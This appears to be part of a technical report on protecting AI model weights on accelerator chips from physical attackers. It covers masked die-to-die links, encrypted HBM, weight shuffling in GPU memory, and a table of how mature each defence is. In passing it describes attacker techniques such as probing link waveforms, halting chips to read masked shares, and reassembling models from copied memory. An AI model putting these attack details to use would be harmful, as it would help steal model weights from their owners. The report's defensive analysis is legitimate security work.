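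### Masking the signals between dies

Masking could also protect die-to-die links like those that Deric and colleagues probed. The sending die would combine each bit *x* with a new random bit *r* and transmit *x* ⊕ *r*, so averaging measurements over many repeats would reveal nothing about *x*.

The receiving die needs *r* to recover *x*. The sender can transmit *r* on a second wire, but this doubles the number of wires and protects only against an attacker who can't read both wires in the same pass. Or both dies can calculate *r* from a shared secret key, which amounts to encrypting the link.

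The random bits also have to arrive very quickly. If NVIDIA masked everything that Rubin reads from its HBM, the chip would need

22 × 10¹² × 8 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁴

of them a second. Links that carry less data would need fewer. The weights would still be readable at both ends of each link, and the work on logic state imaging showed that masking fails if an attacker can halt the chip and read all the shares. Masking would therefore make waveform probing of links much harder without protecting the dies themselves.

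### Encrypting accelerator memory

Encrypted HBM would protect the weights in the memory stacks and on their way across the interposer. A common method is counter mode, in which the chip stores data P as

C = P ⊕ E(K, a, v).

Here K is a secret key, *a* the memory address and *v* a version number that increases whenever the chip writes new data to that address. The chip can calculate E(K, a, v) while the encrypted data are still on their way from memory, so decryption need not add much delay.

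Storing the version numbers can take up a lot of memory. CPU designs often store one for every small block of memory, along with a fingerprint to detect tampering. Yang and Jog note in *LÆGIS* that Intel's SGX reserved 25% of its protected memory for this information. A quarter of Rubin's memory would be 72 gigabytes, enough to hold a fairly large model.

Protecting weights should add much less overhead than this comparison suggests. Weights don't change while the model is in use, so one version number could in principle cover all of them, and keeping them secret doesn't require the fingerprints. Activations are harder to protect because the chip constantly overwrites them, but they take up a different part of the memory and could be protected separately. The main overhead for weights would then be the decryption circuits. By the earlier estimate, Rubin would need the equivalent of nearly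 700 of them.

Researchers have designed memory encryption for GPUs, but some of the newest work on GPU security does not use it. LÆGIS, which Yang and Jog presented in June 2026, speeds up confidential computing when a program needs more memory than the GPU has. At present, the CPU encrypts each page only when the GPU requests it, at about 1.3 gigabytes a second. LÆGIS lets the CPU encrypt pages in advance by keeping a table of encryption counters in HBM, which made programs 2.22 times as fast on average in simulation. The GPU decrypts the data before storing it in HBM.

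LÆGIS therefore relies even more heavily on attackers being unable to reach the HBM. Yang and Jog defend this assumption by pointing to HBM's place inside the package and the vertical connections through its stacked dies. They add that nobody has publicly carried out a Rowhammer attack on a GPU's HBM. Rowhammer flips bits by accessing nearby memory very often, so the lack of a public attack is little evidence about whether somebody could read HBM with physical equipment.

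Another reason *CloakLM* gives for leaving HBM unencrypted is that encryption would add a prohibitive overhead to every access, but the paper gives no measurement of that overhead. The claim may be true of designs that also check every block for tampering, but it is less convincing for encryption alone, especially for weights that never change.

Even perfect HBM encryption would leave the key on the processor die and the weights unencrypted between the decryption circuits and the arithmetic units. An attacker would have to look for the weights among the densest logic in the package instead of in the memory or on the links. Combining encrypted HBM with backside power delivery looks promising because the power delivery metal would cover the area where the weights are unencrypted.

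### Shuffling the weights in memory

Software can make stolen memory harder to interpret without encrypting it. AI programs normally store a model's weights in long continuous stretches, in the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the memory can use this order to reassemble the model. *CloakLM* instead loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across the memory in 2-megabyte pages. It also fills spare capacity on the link between CPU and GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over that link.

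The researchers tested this on NVIDIA L40S GPUs. With Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, *CloakLM* cut the share of memory in continuous stretches from 91.41% to 2.38%. They then copied the GPU's memory and tried to reassemble models, assuming the attacker knew the architecture and had one correct answer to check against. They rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without *CloakLM*, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it.

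A model of 64 megabytes fills 32 pages, which can be in

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

different orders. This explains why trying one order after another fails, but it is not a measure of security in the way that the length of an encryption key is. The numbers inside each page stay readable and in their original order, and the test does not show how a more sophisticated attacker would fare.

The overhead is low. Shuffling takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU and has no measurable effect on the model's speed afterwards. The extra traffic on the link adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, but it raises the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Operators can repeat the shuffling during use, which would also interrupt an attacker averaging readings from one place in memory.

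*CloakLM* aims to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. The researchers accept that someone with unrestricted physical control can always recover data at some level. They didn't test laser attacks. Shuffling weights in memory can't hide them in the arithmetic units, which have to receive them in the right order.

### Prototypes and products

The table compares the defences by how far their development has come.

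| Defence | Most advanced public evidence | Status | Requires changes to the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanopyramids | No test on a fabricated chip by 2024 | Research | Yes |
| Buried backside metal | 130 nm cryptographic chip | Prototype | Yes |
| Backside power delivery | No security test | Intel is shipping it; TSMC plans production | Yes |
| Laser sensors | 28 nm test chip and FPGA | Prototypes for probing; product for faults | Yes |
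| Impedance monitoring | 16 nm chip on one board | Prototype | Yes, on an accelerator |
| Erasing enclosures | Devices that store keys | Products for keys, not accelerators | No, but the server needs a new design |
| Masked links between dies | No test on an accelerator | Concept | Yes |
| Encrypted HBM | Designs for GPUs | Research; CPUs already encrypt their memory | Yes |
| Shuffled memory | L40S GPUs, against copied memory | Prototype software | No |

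None of these defences stops the weights from being readable in the arithmetic units. Coatings, metal and enclosures are meant to keep an attacker from seeing inside, and sensors are meant to raise an alarm. Masked links, encrypted memory and shuffling protect the weights only before they reach the arithmetic units.

Chip makers have to include most of the defences in the design before manufacturing. A sensor needs transistors and a place among the circuits it protects. Encryption engines have to fit between the memory connection and the processor's caches without slowing either. Coatings and buried metal add manufacturing steps and affect how well the chip sheds heat.

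Much of this research uses FPGAs, so it can make defences seem easier to add to existing chips than they are. Mosavirik, Tajik, Monfared and their colleagues could load a new sensor onto a chip they had already bought and try it the same day. GPU owners cannot add circuits this way. For accelerators now in service, operators can change only the software, the server around the package and the building's rules.

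This is why the draft SL5 standard urges developers to talk to accelerator makers early. heise reported that samples of NVIDIA's Feynman chip could appear as early as 2027. If so, NVIDIA has probably settled most of the design already, and any protection not yet included may have to wait for a later generation.
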